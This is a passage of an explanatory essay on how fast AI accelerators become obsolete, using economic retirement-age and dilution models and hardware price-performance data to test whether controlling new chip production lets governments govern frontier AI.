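# How Fast AI Chips Become Obsolete, and Whether Controlling New Production Controls Frontier AI

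## The claim that controlling new chips controls frontier AI

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the calculations used in artificial intelligence. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and the tensor processing units (TPUs) that Google designs for its own data centres. Accelerators improve quickly, so some writers on AI policy argue that old ones soon stop mattering, and that whoever controls the production of new ones controls who can build the most capable ("frontier") AI systems. If they are right, governments can leave alone the chips already in data centres around the world and monitor a handful of factories instead.

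### Accelerators and the firms that make them

An ordinary computer processor, or CPU, handles many kinds of task, largely in sequence. AI models repeat the same simple calculations, most of which do not depend on one another, so an accelerator does a great many at once. It also uses less precise numbers, which take fewer transistors (the tiny switches that make up a chip) to process. *AI Chips*, a 2020 report by Saif Khan and Alexander Mann for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), put the advantage over CPUs at tens to thousands of times.

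Developers use accelerators first to train a model, which means fitting it to large amounts of data, and then to run it for users, which is called inference. A leading model is too large to fit on a few chips, let alone to train on them in a reasonable time, so developers connect thousands of chips into a cluster with very fast links. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, reported that the computing power used to train notable models had doubled about every six months, a 350-million-fold rise in 13 years. Price-performance, the computing speed that a dollar of chip buys, doubled only every two to two and a half years. So better price-performance supplied only one of every four or five doublings in training compute, and developers got most of the rest by buying more chips.

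In March 2025 the largest cluster was Colossus, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimated its hardware cost at $7 billion and its power demand at 300 megawatts, as much as 250,000 households use. If the trend held, the leading cluster in June 2030 would contain two million chips and cost $200 billion.

Very few firms can supply such orders. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre GPUs when Sastry and colleagues wrote. It designs its chips, and the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes them in factories known as fabs. TSMC also makes chips for most of Nvidia's rivals. It relies on machines that print circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML builds them. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory that sits beside the processor. Designers cannot easily switch manufacturers because,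 as IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* explains, engineers design each chip for one manufacturing process, using a kit of data that the fab provides.

Supply is also slow to grow. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, quoted TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, as saying that the bottleneck was TSMC's wafer output, not electric power. Chipmakers hesitate to expand because fabs take years and vast sums to build, and earlier booms left them with too much capacity. The main supplier outside this chain is the Chinese company Huawei, which lost access to TSMC under US export controls and relies on separate manufacturing. The research group Epoch AI put Huawei's share at roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025.

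### The argument, premise by premise

The parts of the claim lie scattered over several works. In order, they run as follows:

1. A new accelerator does much more computing per dollar than an old one.
2. Old accelerators therefore soon become uncompetitive for leading work.
3. Developers who want to stay at the frontier must keep buying new ones.
4. A few firms in a few countries make nearly all the new ones, so governments can control new production.
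5. Whoever controls new production therefore governs the frontier, even while leaving alone the stock, meaning all the working chips that already exist.

Premise 4 is well supported, at least for now, and hardly anyone disputes premise 1. The first problem is the "therefore" in premise 2. Price-performance includes the purchase price, which matters a great deal to a developer deciding what to buy. But the owner of an old chip has already spent that money, so whether to keep running it depends on whether it still earns more than its power, cooling, space and upkeep cost. An old chip can therefore remain well worth running even when a new one is by far the better purchase.

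Premise 3, however, does not really depend on premise 2. Even if old chips stayed as useful as on the day they arrived, a developer who bought no more would fall behind, because everyone else's clusters would keep growing and its share of the world's computing power would shrink. This shrinking share is dilution, while obsolescence is the value an old chip loses because newer chips do the same work more cheaply. People confuse the two because both make an old chip count for less, but dilution can happen even if chips never improve. A cap on the number of chips that still let designers improve them would therefore slow dilution much more than obsolescence.

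### Who has argued it

Interest in using chips to control AI predates any argument about how chips age. Khan (2019), in *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States*, identified the equipment that prints circuits as the key constraint on Chinese chipmaking, since only Dutch and Japanese companies sold the essential machines. CSET's *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence* called for controls on that equipment first. It described the chips themselves as "not yet a promising target", because a country that could buy the machines but not the chips would build its own fabs. These arguments support premise 4. They concern what a country can make or buy, and don't depend on chips ageing.

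Khan and Mann's April 2020 report for CSET appears to contain the earliest explicit statement of premise 2. They argued that older AI chips have larger transistors that draw more power, so energy bills "quickly balloon to unaffordable levels". They concluded that overall costs and delays were at least ten times greater than with state-of-the-art chips, which made it "virtually impossible" to work at the frontier without the latest ones.

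In Khan and Mann's claim, "older" refers to the size of the transistors, not the chip's age, so a new chip from an outdated fab counts as old. Their comparison suits the question they were asking, whether a country confined to outdated technology could compete, but it doesn't show how many years a good chip stays useful after purchase. Energy is a running cost, so a tenfold gap in energy use would also matter for chips already bought, but a gap that large takes years to develop. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that computing per watt in leading clusters improved by a factor of 1.34 a year, and at that pace a tenfold difference takes nearly eight years.

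In the June 2023 podcast interview *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*, 80,000 Hours host Rob Wiblin asked why China could not train a model like OpenAI's GPT-4 by running older chips for longer. Heim, then a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, conceded that the American export controls did not prevent this yet. But he said they would become "exponentially more effective over time" because the leaders keep building bigger clusters and the chips in them keep getting better.

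A hypothetical example shows how the two reasons combine. Suppose the leaders double their number of chips every year, and each year's chip is twice as fast as the last. After two years they have four times as many chips, each four times as fast. A developer limited to the original chip would then need sixteen times the leaders' original number to keep up, and would have to power them and wire them together. Better chips account for only a factor of four. The other factor of four comes from dilution, which would happen even if chips never got faster.

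In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed that accelerators should log traces of their own activity, so that inspectors could check whether anyone had broken agreed rules on training. Counting new chips looked feasible, because fewer than two dozen fabs in the world could make them. The existing stock was a problem, because companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the necessary security features and some perhaps impossible for governments to find. Shavit answered that the importance of these chips "may gradually decrease with Moore's Law", the long-run tendency of chips to hold ever more transistors. This is a much more cautious version of premise 2, and Shavit did not rely on it heavily. He accepted that, because of unmonitored chips, inspectors could not count on detecting training runs below a certain size.

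The premise does not appear in Sastry and colleagues' paper, one of the fullest treatments of computing power as a policy tool. They base their case on four properties, none of which depends on a chip's age. Large clusters are detectable because they fill big buildings and use a lot of electricity. Chips are excludable, since whoever holds one can keep others from using it. Chips are also quantifiable, and their supply chain is concentrated.

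The later parts of the paper come closer. The authors consider a legal limit on the number of AI chips made each year, and also a "compute reserve", in which governments would buy most or all of the leading new chips and choose how quickly to release them. They note that the reserve would not affect access to existing compute, and that it would slow AI progress without reversing it. So they do consider acting on new production alone, but they expect a much weaker effect than the one stated in premise 5. Their only remark about ageing is that chips would lose value while in the reserve.

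Elsewhere, Sastry and colleagues treat hardware progress as a problem for the policy. Each year a dollar buys more computing, so any given capability becomes cheaper to reach and harder to police. They also expect people cut off from the best chips to look for ways to use larger numbers of worse ones.

Shorter and more popular versions of the case also offer little direct argument for obsolescence, though the case depends heavily on it. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) restates the four properties but does not discuss whether old chips become obsolete. An essay in Asterisk magazine, which argues for a registry of advanced chips, raises the possibility that Chinese laboratories without access to the newest chips might link older ones together, which would count against premise 2. The essay predicts that this would be much less efficient and says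 intelligence agencies could probably detect the effort.

### Four lives of a chip

Part of the difficulty is that "how long does a chip last?" can mean at least four things.

| Life | When it ends | What it mainly depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Physical life | The chip fails | Wear, heat, quality of manufacture |
| Accounting life | The owner has finished spreading the chip's cost over its accounts | A schedule that the company chooses |
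| Economic life | The chip no longer earns more than it costs to run | The price of computing, and of power and space |
| Frontier-training life | The last leading model trained on that type of chip appears (counting from the chip's release) | What else the leading developers can get |

A figure for one of these lifespans is poor evidence about another. Fortune (2025) reported that AI shares had lost momentum partly because investors feared that the largest cloud companies were not accounting correctly for the depreciation of their chips. Michael Burry, the investor known for predicting the 2008 American housing crash, was prominent in the dispute. If the critics are right, the chips' accounting lives are longer than their economic lives, and the companies have overstated their profits. But shortening a depreciation schedule does not change how fast a chip runs. Physical life is also a poor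 guide to economic life, since a chip that works perfectly may cost more in electricity than anyone will pay for its output.

Frontier-training life is the measure of chip lifespan that matters most for the claim, but it is also the easiest to misread. Leading developers often have other work for a type of chip after they stop training on it. Sastry and colleagues judged that most AI computing already went to inference, and a chip can keep serving users for years after its last major training run. More importantly, frontier-training life reflects the choices of developers who could buy better chips. Developers who moved on after a few years might still have been able to train frontier models on the old chips, more slowly and with more of them, if nothing newer had been available.

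### Denied to one, or limited for all

Whether there are newer chips to move to depends on the policy. Under selective denial, one country or group cannot buy new chips while others still can. The main example is the American controls on China, though a January 2026 rule loosened them. According to IFP, a Washington think tank, the rule permits case-by-case sales of Nvidia's H200, a chip one generation behind the company's best. A general production limit caps or halts production for everyone, like the yearly quota that Sastry and colleagues discuss.

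Chips age differently under selective denial than under a complete halt. Under selective denial, the rest of the world keeps building larger clusters out of better chips, so the denied party's stock becomes obsolete and makes up a shrinking share of the total, much as Heim described. Under a complete halt, neither happens, because no better chips arrive to undercut the old ones and the total stops growing. Old chips would probably gain value. Sastry and colleagues expect a quota to raise the price of computing, and at a higher price a chip earns more than its running cost for longer. Evidence that chips age fast in a market full of new ones therefore can't be assumed to apply when production stops.

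It also matters whether governing the frontier is meant to make a rival fall behind the leaders or to keep someone, or everyone, from reaching a particular capability, such as real help with designing a pathogen. Sastry and colleagues draw this distinction between relative and absolute capability. Better algorithms steadily reduce the computing power needed to match a given model, such as GPT-4, even as the computing power needed for the best current model rises. A developer with a fixed stock of chips can therefore become more capable each year while falling further behind the leaders.

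Selective denial may thus work very well against a rival's lead but only delay the rival's arrival at a dangerous capability. The length of the delay depends on the size and age of the chip stock and the speed of algorithmic progress. A general limit, by contrast, leaves nobody behind a competitor with newer hardware. The developers who already own the largest clusters keep their advantage and continue to find better algorithms to run on them. The next frontier model would then be trained on the old chips that premise 5 would leave uncontrolled.

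## Economic models of when old chips stop being worth running

Economists had a rule for when to scrap working machines long before AI chips existed. An owner should keep a machine for as long as it brings in more than it costs to run, because the purchase price is already spent (a sunk cost). The economist W. E. G. Salter used this rule in *Productivity and Technical Change* (1960) to explain why modern and outdated factories operate side by side in the same industry. A firm builds a new plant only if it expects revenue to cover construction, wages and materials, but it keeps an old plant open as long as revenue covers wages and materials.

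How long this takes depends on what closes the gap between revenue and running cost. Around the same time, Robert Solow built models in which each year's machines (a "vintage") are better than the last. In his original version, a firm never retires a machine that still works. It moves workers to newer machines, and the old machine's earnings shrink but never reach zero. Diewert (2013), in *Aggregation of Capital*, describes how Solow, Tobin, von Weizsäcker and Yaari loosened the assumptions in 1966. Firms then chose when to retire a machine, and they did so because rising wages eventually made its workers cost more than their output was worth.

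Whelan's *Computers, Obsolescence, and Productivity* (2002) adapted Solow's model to computers, which are a closer match for AI chips. In Whelan's version, the owner pays a fixed support cost each year for every computer in use. As better and cheaper computers arrive, an old one earns less, and the owner retires it once its earnings no longer cover that cost.

### The retirement age

A simplified version of this model takes only a few lines. Suppose a new chip starts by earning R dollars a year in rent, meaning what customers would pay for its computing. The rental price of computing falls at a continuous rate g, because newer chips do the same work for less. After t years the chip earns R × e^(−gt). Its running cost stays at sR a year, where s is a share of the initial rental income. The owner retires the chip at age T, when income has fallen to the running cost:

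R × e^(−gT) = sR

Dividing by R and taking logarithms gives:

**T = ln(1/s) / g**

The retirement date does not depend on the chip's purchase price. Suppose s is 20% and price-performance improves by 49% a year, the rate in Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar*. If rental prices fall to match, g is ln(1.49), or about 0.40, and the owner retires the chip after 4.0 years. If price-performance improves by only 20% a year, the owner retires it after 8.8 years. If rental prices stay flat, income never falls to the running cost, and the owner has no economic reason to retire a working chip.

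| Running cost as a share of initial rental income | Retirement age at 49% improvement a year | Retirement age at 20% improvement a year | Retirement age if rental prices stay flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7.5 years | 16.4 years | None |
| 10% | 5.8 years | 12.6 years | None |
| 20% | 4.0 years | 8.8 years | None |
| 40% | 2.3 years | 5.0 years | None |

Halving g doubles the chip's economic life, whereas halving the running cost adds a fixed number of years, 1.7 at the faster pace of improvement and 3.8 at the slower one. Someone with cheaper power may therefore buy a chip that another owner has retired, because they can run it profitably for longer.

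A running cost of 20% looks high if it consists mainly of electricity. Epoch AI puts the price of an H100 in 2022 at $34,000 and the power draw of a single AI chip at around 1,000 watts. At an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, a year of continuous use costs about $700 in electricity. To recover $34,000 over the four years in the example, even without interest, the chip would have to earn about $28,000 a year at first. A fifth of that is about $5,700, or eight times the electricity bill, so cooling, space and upkeep would have to make up the rest.

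Energy is also a small share of estimated total costs. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, spread the price of hardware over its use and found that energy averaged 9% of the combined cost of hardware and energy in frontier training. If total running costs were also 9% of initial rental income, the formula would give a life of 6.0 years at the faster pace and 13.2 at the slower one. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* compared the three-year cost of a 400-megawatt data centre in the two countries. Construction and hardware explained nearly all of the difference, and electricity and water were "essentially rounding errors".

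Whelan's full model provides a check, because it includes interest and requires the computer to pay for itself. It sets two conditions: earnings just cover the support cost at retirement, and the surplus before then, discounted for interest, adds up to the purchase price. For a machine that does not wear out, the two combine into:

e^((r+g)T) = (r + g)(1/c + 1/r) × e^(rT) − g/r

Here r is the interest rate and c is the yearly support cost as a share of the purchase price, not of rental income. T has to be found numerically. Whelan estimated c at 17% for mainframes and 5% for storage devices, using an interest rate of 6.75%. With that interest rate and the 49% pace of AI chips, retirement comes after about 4.1 years if c is 17% and 6.3 years if it is 5%. These ages are close to those from the simple formula, so leaving out interest changes the result little. The support cost is a bigger uncertainty.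 In the 1990s it was largely wages. Whelan cites a finding by the consultancy Gartner that in 1998 firms spent $2.30 on IT staff and consultants for every dollar of hardware. An AI data centre probably has a different mix of costs.

Both versions assume that rental prices fall smoothly. But the 49% rate comes from purchase prices, and rental prices may not follow them when demand for computing exceeds supply. The simple formula also holds the running cost constant. If power became more expensive, owners would retire chips sooner even if no better ones had appeared. Rising wages have a similar effect in the 1966 model.

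The formula also assumes that the chip is always busy, that all computing sells at one price, and that the owner wants a profit. In practice, a chip with too little memory for the newest models could suddenly lose its most lucrative work, then spend years on less lucrative tasks. A government that wants a particular capability may run its chips at a loss for as long as it can afford to.

### Losing value without losing output

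In the four-year example, a two-year-old chip earns 45% of its initial rental income. Its resale value has fallen further, to about 18% of the purchase price, because a buyer would get only two more years of shrinking surplus. Yet it does as much computing as when it was new. Whelan compares it to a lightbulb that burns at full power for exactly ten years while losing about a tenth of its original value each year.

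The standard method of measuring depreciation comes from Charles Hulten and Frank Wykoff, who in 1981 inferred it from the prices of used assets. Retired machines no longer have a price, so they multiplied the average price of machines of a given age by the proportion still in use. Without that correction, second-hand prices make old equipment look more valuable than it is.

Stephen Oliner followed the same approach for IBM computing equipment. Even after he adjusted for the better quality of new machines, the depreciation rates that US statisticians derived from his work for 1997 were around 30% a year. In Solow's original model, any depreciation left after that adjustment must come from physical wear. Whelan doubted that wear was the cause, because IBM sold its machines with contracts to repair or replace whatever wore out. Depreciation also sped up as most types of equipment aged, which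 makes sense if buyers expected the machines to be retired.

Whelan's model fitted the figures for mainframes with a typical error of one percentage point, compared with six for a model that assumed a constant rate of loss, and it didn't need physical wear to explain the losses. It worked less well for printers. The best fit attributed their entire loss to wear, at 35% a year, which is hard to believe of machines under the same repair contracts. Whelan points out that printers had improved much more slowly than other equipment, so the model predicts little obsolescence for them.

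Official statistics weighted old computers by their remaining value and so undercounted the computing power in use. Whelan estimated that the productive stock in 1997 was larger than the official figure by 24% for storage devices, 44% for personal computers and 72% for mainframes. Similarly, a government that judged the uncontrolled stock of AI chips by its resale value would underestimate how much computing it could do. Even Whelan's figures leave out working machines that their owners had retired. Retired AI chips that still work could matter if someone else bought them or switched them back on.

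### When power or space is the limit

So far, the owner has been able to add a new chip without removing an old one. A data centre that has used all its power or space does not have that option. Keeping the old chip then has a further cost, namely the profit that a new chip would earn in its place after paying for itself. Call this forgone profit mR a year, for the same amount of power or space. If it stays constant, the owner retires the old chip when its income falls to the running cost plus the forgone profit:

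**T = ln(1/(s + m)) / g**

With s and m both at 20%, the old chip is worth running for 2.3 years instead of 4.0 at the faster pace of improvement, and for 5.0 years instead of 8.8 at the slower pace.

If power is the limit, the forgone profit depends heavily on how much more computing a new chip gets from each watt. NVIDIA says that one megawatt of its Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, produces up to 180,000 tokens (fragments of text) a second. It says that its next generation, Blackwell, produces ten times as much on mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token. An operator who kept a megawatt of Hoppers would then give up about 1.6 million tokens a second. However, NVIDIA has an interest in these figures because it sells the chips, and part of the gain comes from a less precise number format that Hopper lacks. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*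 found that computing per watt in leading clusters improved 1.34-fold a year, which would amount to about 1.8-fold in two years. That study measured basic computing speed, not tokens, so its figure isn't directly comparable with NVIDIA's.

A large gain in efficiency does not by itself justify replacing old chips, because the owner still has to buy the new ones. If the new chips would use the same total power as the old ones, the electricity bill stays the same, so replacement is worthwhile only if the extra computing is worth more than the yearly cost of the new hardware.

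CNAS reported that power was the most common constraint on operators in 2024 and 2025, but that chip production was becoming the tightest one in 2026. An operator with spare power and no new chips to use it has no reason to unplug old ones, so a chip due for replacement in 2025 might have been worth keeping a year later. A developer cut off from new chips by export controls also gives up nothing by keeping its old ones, so m is zero and the chips stay worth running longer than they would for a better-supplied rival.

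### Khan and Mann's cost model

Khan and Mann's 2020 report for CSET uses a similar cost model. Its companion brief, *Why AI Chips Matter* (Khan 2020), reports that state-of-the-art chips were at least ten times more cost-effective than "similar old technology chips" over a typical three-year life, counting both production and operation. The brief also gives a figure of 100 to 10,000 times, but that includes the gain from using specialised AI chips instead of ordinary processors, so only the factor of ten applies to outdated technology alone.

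In a footnote, Khan defines "state-of-the-art" as chips with transistors of 16 nanometres or smaller. At the time, this covered four generations of manufacturing technology, the oldest of which was five years old. The factor of ten compares these four generations with all earlier ones, so it is a poor measure of how a chip compares with its immediate successor.

The model's production prices appear in *Analysts believe that a single TSMC 5nm wafer costs $17,000*, an article from the technology site TechSpot. They are estimates of what a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other firms' designs, would have charged in 2020:

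| Manufacturing generation | Start of mass production | Price per wafer | Price per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16/12 nm | 2015 | $3,984 | $331 |
| 10 nm | 2017 | $5,992 | $274 |
| 7 nm | 2018 | $9,346 | $233 |
| 5 nm | 2020 | $16,988 | $238 |

A wafer is the silicon disc from which a foundry cuts chips. Dividing the wafer price by the chip price gives about 12 chips per wafer in the oldest generation and 71 in the newest. The "chip" in the model therefore seems to be a fixed amount of circuitry, which takes up less silicon as transistors shrink. The chip price varies by less than a third across the four generations. Khan and Mann attribute the much larger gap with older chips to energy.

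The $238 figure is too low for deciding when to retire a chip, because it leaves out memory, packaging, the designer's profit and other parts of the price a buyer pays. Suppose an owner's old chips together use ten times as much electricity as one new chip that could do the same work. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, three years of electricity costs about $21,000 for the old chips and $2,100 for a new chip drawing 1,000 watts. If the new chip costs $238, switching cuts the total to about $2,300, a ninefold saving that is close to Khan and Mann's result. If it costs $34,000, switching raises the total to about $36,000, so keeping the old chips is cheaper.

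This comparison depends on the other running costs. If cooling, space and upkeep together cost as much as electricity, the old chips cost $42,000 over three years and the new one $38,000, so replacing them is slightly cheaper. But a tenfold energy gap is an extreme case, since it takes nearly eight years to develop at the rate leading clusters improve. Smaller transistors alone would take longer. Moving from 7 to 5 nanometres cuts power use by 30% for the same performance, according to TechSpot, so a tenfold saving would take between six and seven such steps.

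The production price makes more sense for Khan and Mann's question, which was about countries with outdated fabs. Such a country would have to make new chips with the old technology, so it would pay the cost of production rather than Nvidia's selling price.

### Dilution

Control over new production can still be powerful when old chips remain useful, because of the arithmetic of growth. Measure the world's stock of AI chips by its total computing power, and suppose that this grows by a factor G each year. The stock n years ago was then 1/Gⁿ of today's. If none of those chips has failed or retired, chips made since then provide the rest:

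**Share made in the last n years = 1 − G^(−n)**

Chips less than two years old make up 75% of the stock if it doubles every year, but only 31% if it grows by 20% a year. Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production* puts growth since 2022 at about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, chips less than two years old would make up 91% of the stock.

Retirements and failures raise the share of new chips. If a fraction f of the old chips is retired or fails each year, and the newest chips all survive, the share becomes 1 − ((1 − f)/G)ⁿ. With 20% growth and 9% losses, chips from the last two years make up 42% of the stock instead of 31%.

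If the world's stock of computing power doubles every year, whoever allocates new production will decide who holds three-quarters of it within two years, even if every old chip still runs at full speed and a good profit. The remaining quarter would be split among many owners. If frontier training requires a large share of the world's computing power in one place, few of them could attempt it without buying more.

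*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) shows that a product's share of revenue can fall much further than its earnings. The data are weekly sales of AI models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can easily switch between models. A leading model's share of revenue fell by 96% in its first year, although its weights (the numbers that training sets) do not wear out. But the median leading model still on sale a year later earned only 8% less, because revenue on the marketplace had grown about twelvefold. OpenRouter grew unusually fast. If it had grown only as fast as the largest developers, the fall in earnings would have been 67 to 78%. Zhang and colleagues warn that their rates do not apply to hardware, because models and chips have different useful lives. Even so, a steep fall in a chip's share is weak evidence that the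 chip has stopped earning.

Dilution also limits the controller's power. As G falls towards 1, the share of computing power that comes from recently made chips falls towards zero. A government that controls new chips gains influence over the total only while production continues on a large scale. If it stops production altogether, it has no new chips to allocate, and existing owners keep all the computing power.

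A quota falls in between. Suppose it lets factories make the same number of chips every year, and each year's chips are 20% faster than the last. If few chips fail, total computing power eventually grows 20% a year. Chips from the latest two years then provide 31% of the total, compared with 75% when computing power doubles every year. Better designs would still undercut old chips, but rental prices would probably fall more slowly because fewer new chips would be on sale.

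### When production stops

A general halt sets g to zero in the formula for the retirement age, because no better chips arrive to push rental prices down. The chip in the four-year example has a running cost of 20% of its initial rental income. Two years after purchase, it earns 45% of that initial income, and in a normal market its owner would retire it after another two years. If production instead stops two years after purchase and rental prices hold steady, the chip keeps earning more than twice its running cost until it breaks.

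Rental prices might well rise during a halt, because the supply of chips would stop growing while demand could keep growing. CNAS found that demand was already outpacing supply in 2026. If prices rose, owners would switch some retired chips back on. For example, if an owner shut down a chip when its income fell to the 20% line, a 50% rise in rental prices would lift that income to 30% and make the chip worth running again.

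Better software complicates this picture because it can reduce the computing each task requires. If customers did not respond by running more tasks, rental prices could fall even without new hardware, and owners would first shut down the chips that cost the most to run. Software that needs a feature found only on recent chips would also put older chips at a disadvantage. But most improvements would presumably help old chips too, and a developer with a fixed number of chips has an incentive to look for methods that suit the chips it has.

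That leaves physical failure as the main way for the stock to shrink. If a constant fraction f of chips fails each year, the time until half are gone is:

**Half-life = ln(2) / −ln(1 − f)**

An illustrative failure rate of 1% a year gives a half-life of about 69 years, and 9% gives about 7 years. After five years, 95% of the chips would still work in the first case and 62% in the second. Neither half-life is a forecast, because failure rates change with age. Faulty units often fail early, and the survivors may run reliably for years before they wear out. A low failure rate in the first few years therefore doesn't show that half of all chips would survive for seven decades. Owners who could not replace broken chips might also repair boards that they now throw away, or run chips more gently to make them last.

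A halt of a few years would therefore leave most of the existing chips working at the lower failure rate, and well over half at the higher one. The designers of such a halt could not rely on obsolescence to take these chips out of use, because the halt itself would stop them from becoming obsolete.

Under selective denial, by contrast, everyone else keeps getting new chips, so the gap keeps growing. Suppose a country holds 10% of the world's computing power when others cut off its supply of new chips, and the world total continues to grow 3.3-fold a year. If the country makes no chips of its own and none of its existing chips fail, its share falls to about 3% after one year and 0.3% after three.

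How long old chips stay worth running in a country cut off from new ones depends on whether they earn the world price for computing or a domestic one. If the country's companies can rent computing abroad, or must compete with foreign AI services, the falling world price sets what an old chip can earn. If the country has access to neither foreign computing nor foreign AI services, computing stays scarce at home, and old chips may earn more than their running cost for much longer than they would elsewhere. Tighter controls could therefore widen the country's gap with the leaders while keeping its old chips in use longer.

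## Hardware data on how fast new chips improve

The four-year chip life in the last section's main example assumes that price-performance improves by 49% a year. That rate comes from a single data series, which starts in 2023 and covers three unusual years.

### Epoch AI's price-performance series

Epoch AI used sales and price estimates for 24 accelerators to calculate how much computing speed the average dollar bought in each quarter from 2023 to 2025. It divided the total speed of all chips sold in the quarter by what buyers paid, in constant 2025 dollars, so chips that attracted more spending count for more. The average rose 2.5-fold over the period. A trend fitted to all twelve quarters gives growth of 49% a year (90% interval 36% to 66%), or a doubling every 1.7 years. The estimate depends a good deal on the method, since comparing only the first and last quarters gives 40% a year.

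Performance per dollar rose by about 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell chips. In the second quarter of 2024, 70% of spending went on NVIDIA's H100 and H200. By the end of 2025, 79% went on two Blackwell chips, the GB200 and GB300. American export rules explain part of the slow growth before mid-2024. To comply with them, NVIDIA sold China a weakened chip, the H20, which offered about a third of the H100's performance per dollar. Without the H20, average performance per dollar in the second quarter of 2024 would have been about 8% higher.

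An H100 bought in early 2023 therefore faced little competition from better chips for about eighteen months, and a great deal after that. If rental prices had followed the same path, the chip's retirement age would hardly change (3.7 years instead of 4.0), but nearly all of the fall in its rental income would come after those eighteen months.

| Chip | Maker | Performance per dollar (H100 at its 2025 price = 1) | Spending, last quarter of 2025 |
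|---|---|---|---|
| H100/H200 | NVIDIA | 1.00 | $0.6 billion |
| GB200 | NVIDIA | 1.76 | $15.5 billion |
| GB300 | NVIDIA | 2.33 | $32.0 billion |
| Trainium2 | Amazon | 4.38 | $1.3 billion |
| TPU v6e | Google | 5.88 | $1.6 billion |

The H100's performance per dollar, adjusted for inflation, also rose by a quarter between 2023 and 2025 because its price fell. Epoch AI puts the price at $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025.

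### How the measure could mislead

Epoch AI measures a chip's speed by multiplying its peak operations per second by the bit width, which is the number of binary digits in each number it processes. A chip can typically do twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so without the multiplication it would score higher merely for working with less precise numbers.

The correction does not work for the GB300. According to NVIDIA, ordinary Blackwell chips do 4-bit operations at twice their 8-bit rate, but Blackwell Ultra, the version in the GB300, does them at three times its 8-bit rate. Epoch AI lists the GB300 as roughly 200 times as fast as NVIDIA's P100 from 2016, which matches the GB300's 4-bit rate. At 8 bits, its score in the table would drop from 2.33 to about 1.55, below the GB200's. The GB300 has more memory than the GB200, but it gives developers whose models need 8-bit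 numbers no more arithmetic speed per dollar.

By contrast, the measure understates how far old chips have fallen behind for developers who can move from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers. A chip built for 4-bit numbers can do twice as many calculations in that format as in 8-bit, but the measure doesn't count this gain.

Also, a chip reaches its peak speed only if its arithmetic units never wait for data. They often wait when a model generates text, because the chip must fetch the model's weights from memory for each new token. Memory has improved more slowly than arithmetic, so for this kind of work the series probably overstates how fast chips become obsolete. But it also leaves out the links between chips, which have recently improved a great deal.

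The prices cover only the chip or the module it sits on. Data Gravity's *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?* (2026) examined purchase orders for GB300 racks, which hold 72 chips each. A rack cost just under $5.0 million, including about $3.4 million for the GPU modules, and installing it in a suitable building brought the total to about $5.7 million. If these other costs rise faster than chip prices, the series overstates how much cheaper computing has become. The series also excludes electricity, so it understates obsolescence where power is scarce and more efficient chips give owners more reason to replace old ones than purchase prices suggest.

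Google and Amazon design their own accelerators and pay manufacturing partners to make them. Epoch AI uses that procurement cost, which leaves out the margin an outside customer would pay. Procurement cost is the right measure for judging when Google should replace its own chips, but it overstates how much new TPUs reduce the value of other companies' GPUs. The effect on the 49% figure is probably small, because most of the spending went to NVIDIA.

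Two smaller choices affect the timing. Epoch AI holds each chip's price fixed over time, except for the H100 and H200, so it misses later discounts that would have made old chips less competitive sooner. It also counts chips when they are sold, although some sit unused for months until a data centre is ready.

### Longer records

Epoch AI found slower improvement in an earlier study. Among 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, performance per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, or 33% a year. For the 26 models that machine-learning researchers commonly used, it doubled every 2.07 years, or 40% a year. At the time, Epoch AI thought a doubling time below two years was implausible, but its new estimate is 1.7 years. These figures don't establish that progress has sped up, because the new estimate falls within the older study's 95% interval for machine-learning GPUs, 1.54 to 3.13 years. The older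 study also measured 32-bit speed, while AI work has since moved to number formats with fewer bits.

Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, followed one maker over a longer period. They collected specifications for 102 data-centre GPUs released between 2007 and 2025 and fitted an exponential trend to each quantity, giving the following yearly growth rates:

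| Quantity | All GPUs | Fastest GPU of each year |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed | 62.3% | 68.7% |
| 32-bit speed | 51.4% | 57.8% |
| Memory size | 23.4% | 29.8% |
| Memory bandwidth | 22.6% | 29.6% |
| Release price | 14.8% | 22.7% |
| Power draw | 4.6% | 8.6% |

For 16-bit work, speed per dollar rose by 41% a year, without adjusting for inflation. NVIDIA seldom publishes prices for these products, and the researchers had to leave out about a third of the GPUs from this calculation. The rate is still reassuringly close to Epoch AI's 49% (45% without adjusting for inflation), given how different the periods and methods are.

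But the 18-year trend includes a jump that can't happen again. NVIDIA's early GPUs had no hardware for 16-bit arithmetic. NVIDIA added it in 2016 and in 2017 introduced tensor cores, which multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that these two changes raised 16-bit speed roughly tenfold. Spread over 18 years, a tenfold jump adds about 14% a year, so without it 16-bit speed would have grown about 43% a year instead of 62%.

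Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can move data to and from its memory, improved far more slowly per dollar, by 7.8% a year. At that pace, bandwidth per dollar takes about nine years to double, and the chip in the four-year example would remain worth running for two decades. Few chips do only work limited by memory bandwidth, but the gap between 41% and 7.8% gives some idea of how much an old chip's useful life depends on its workload.

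### Generations compared on real work

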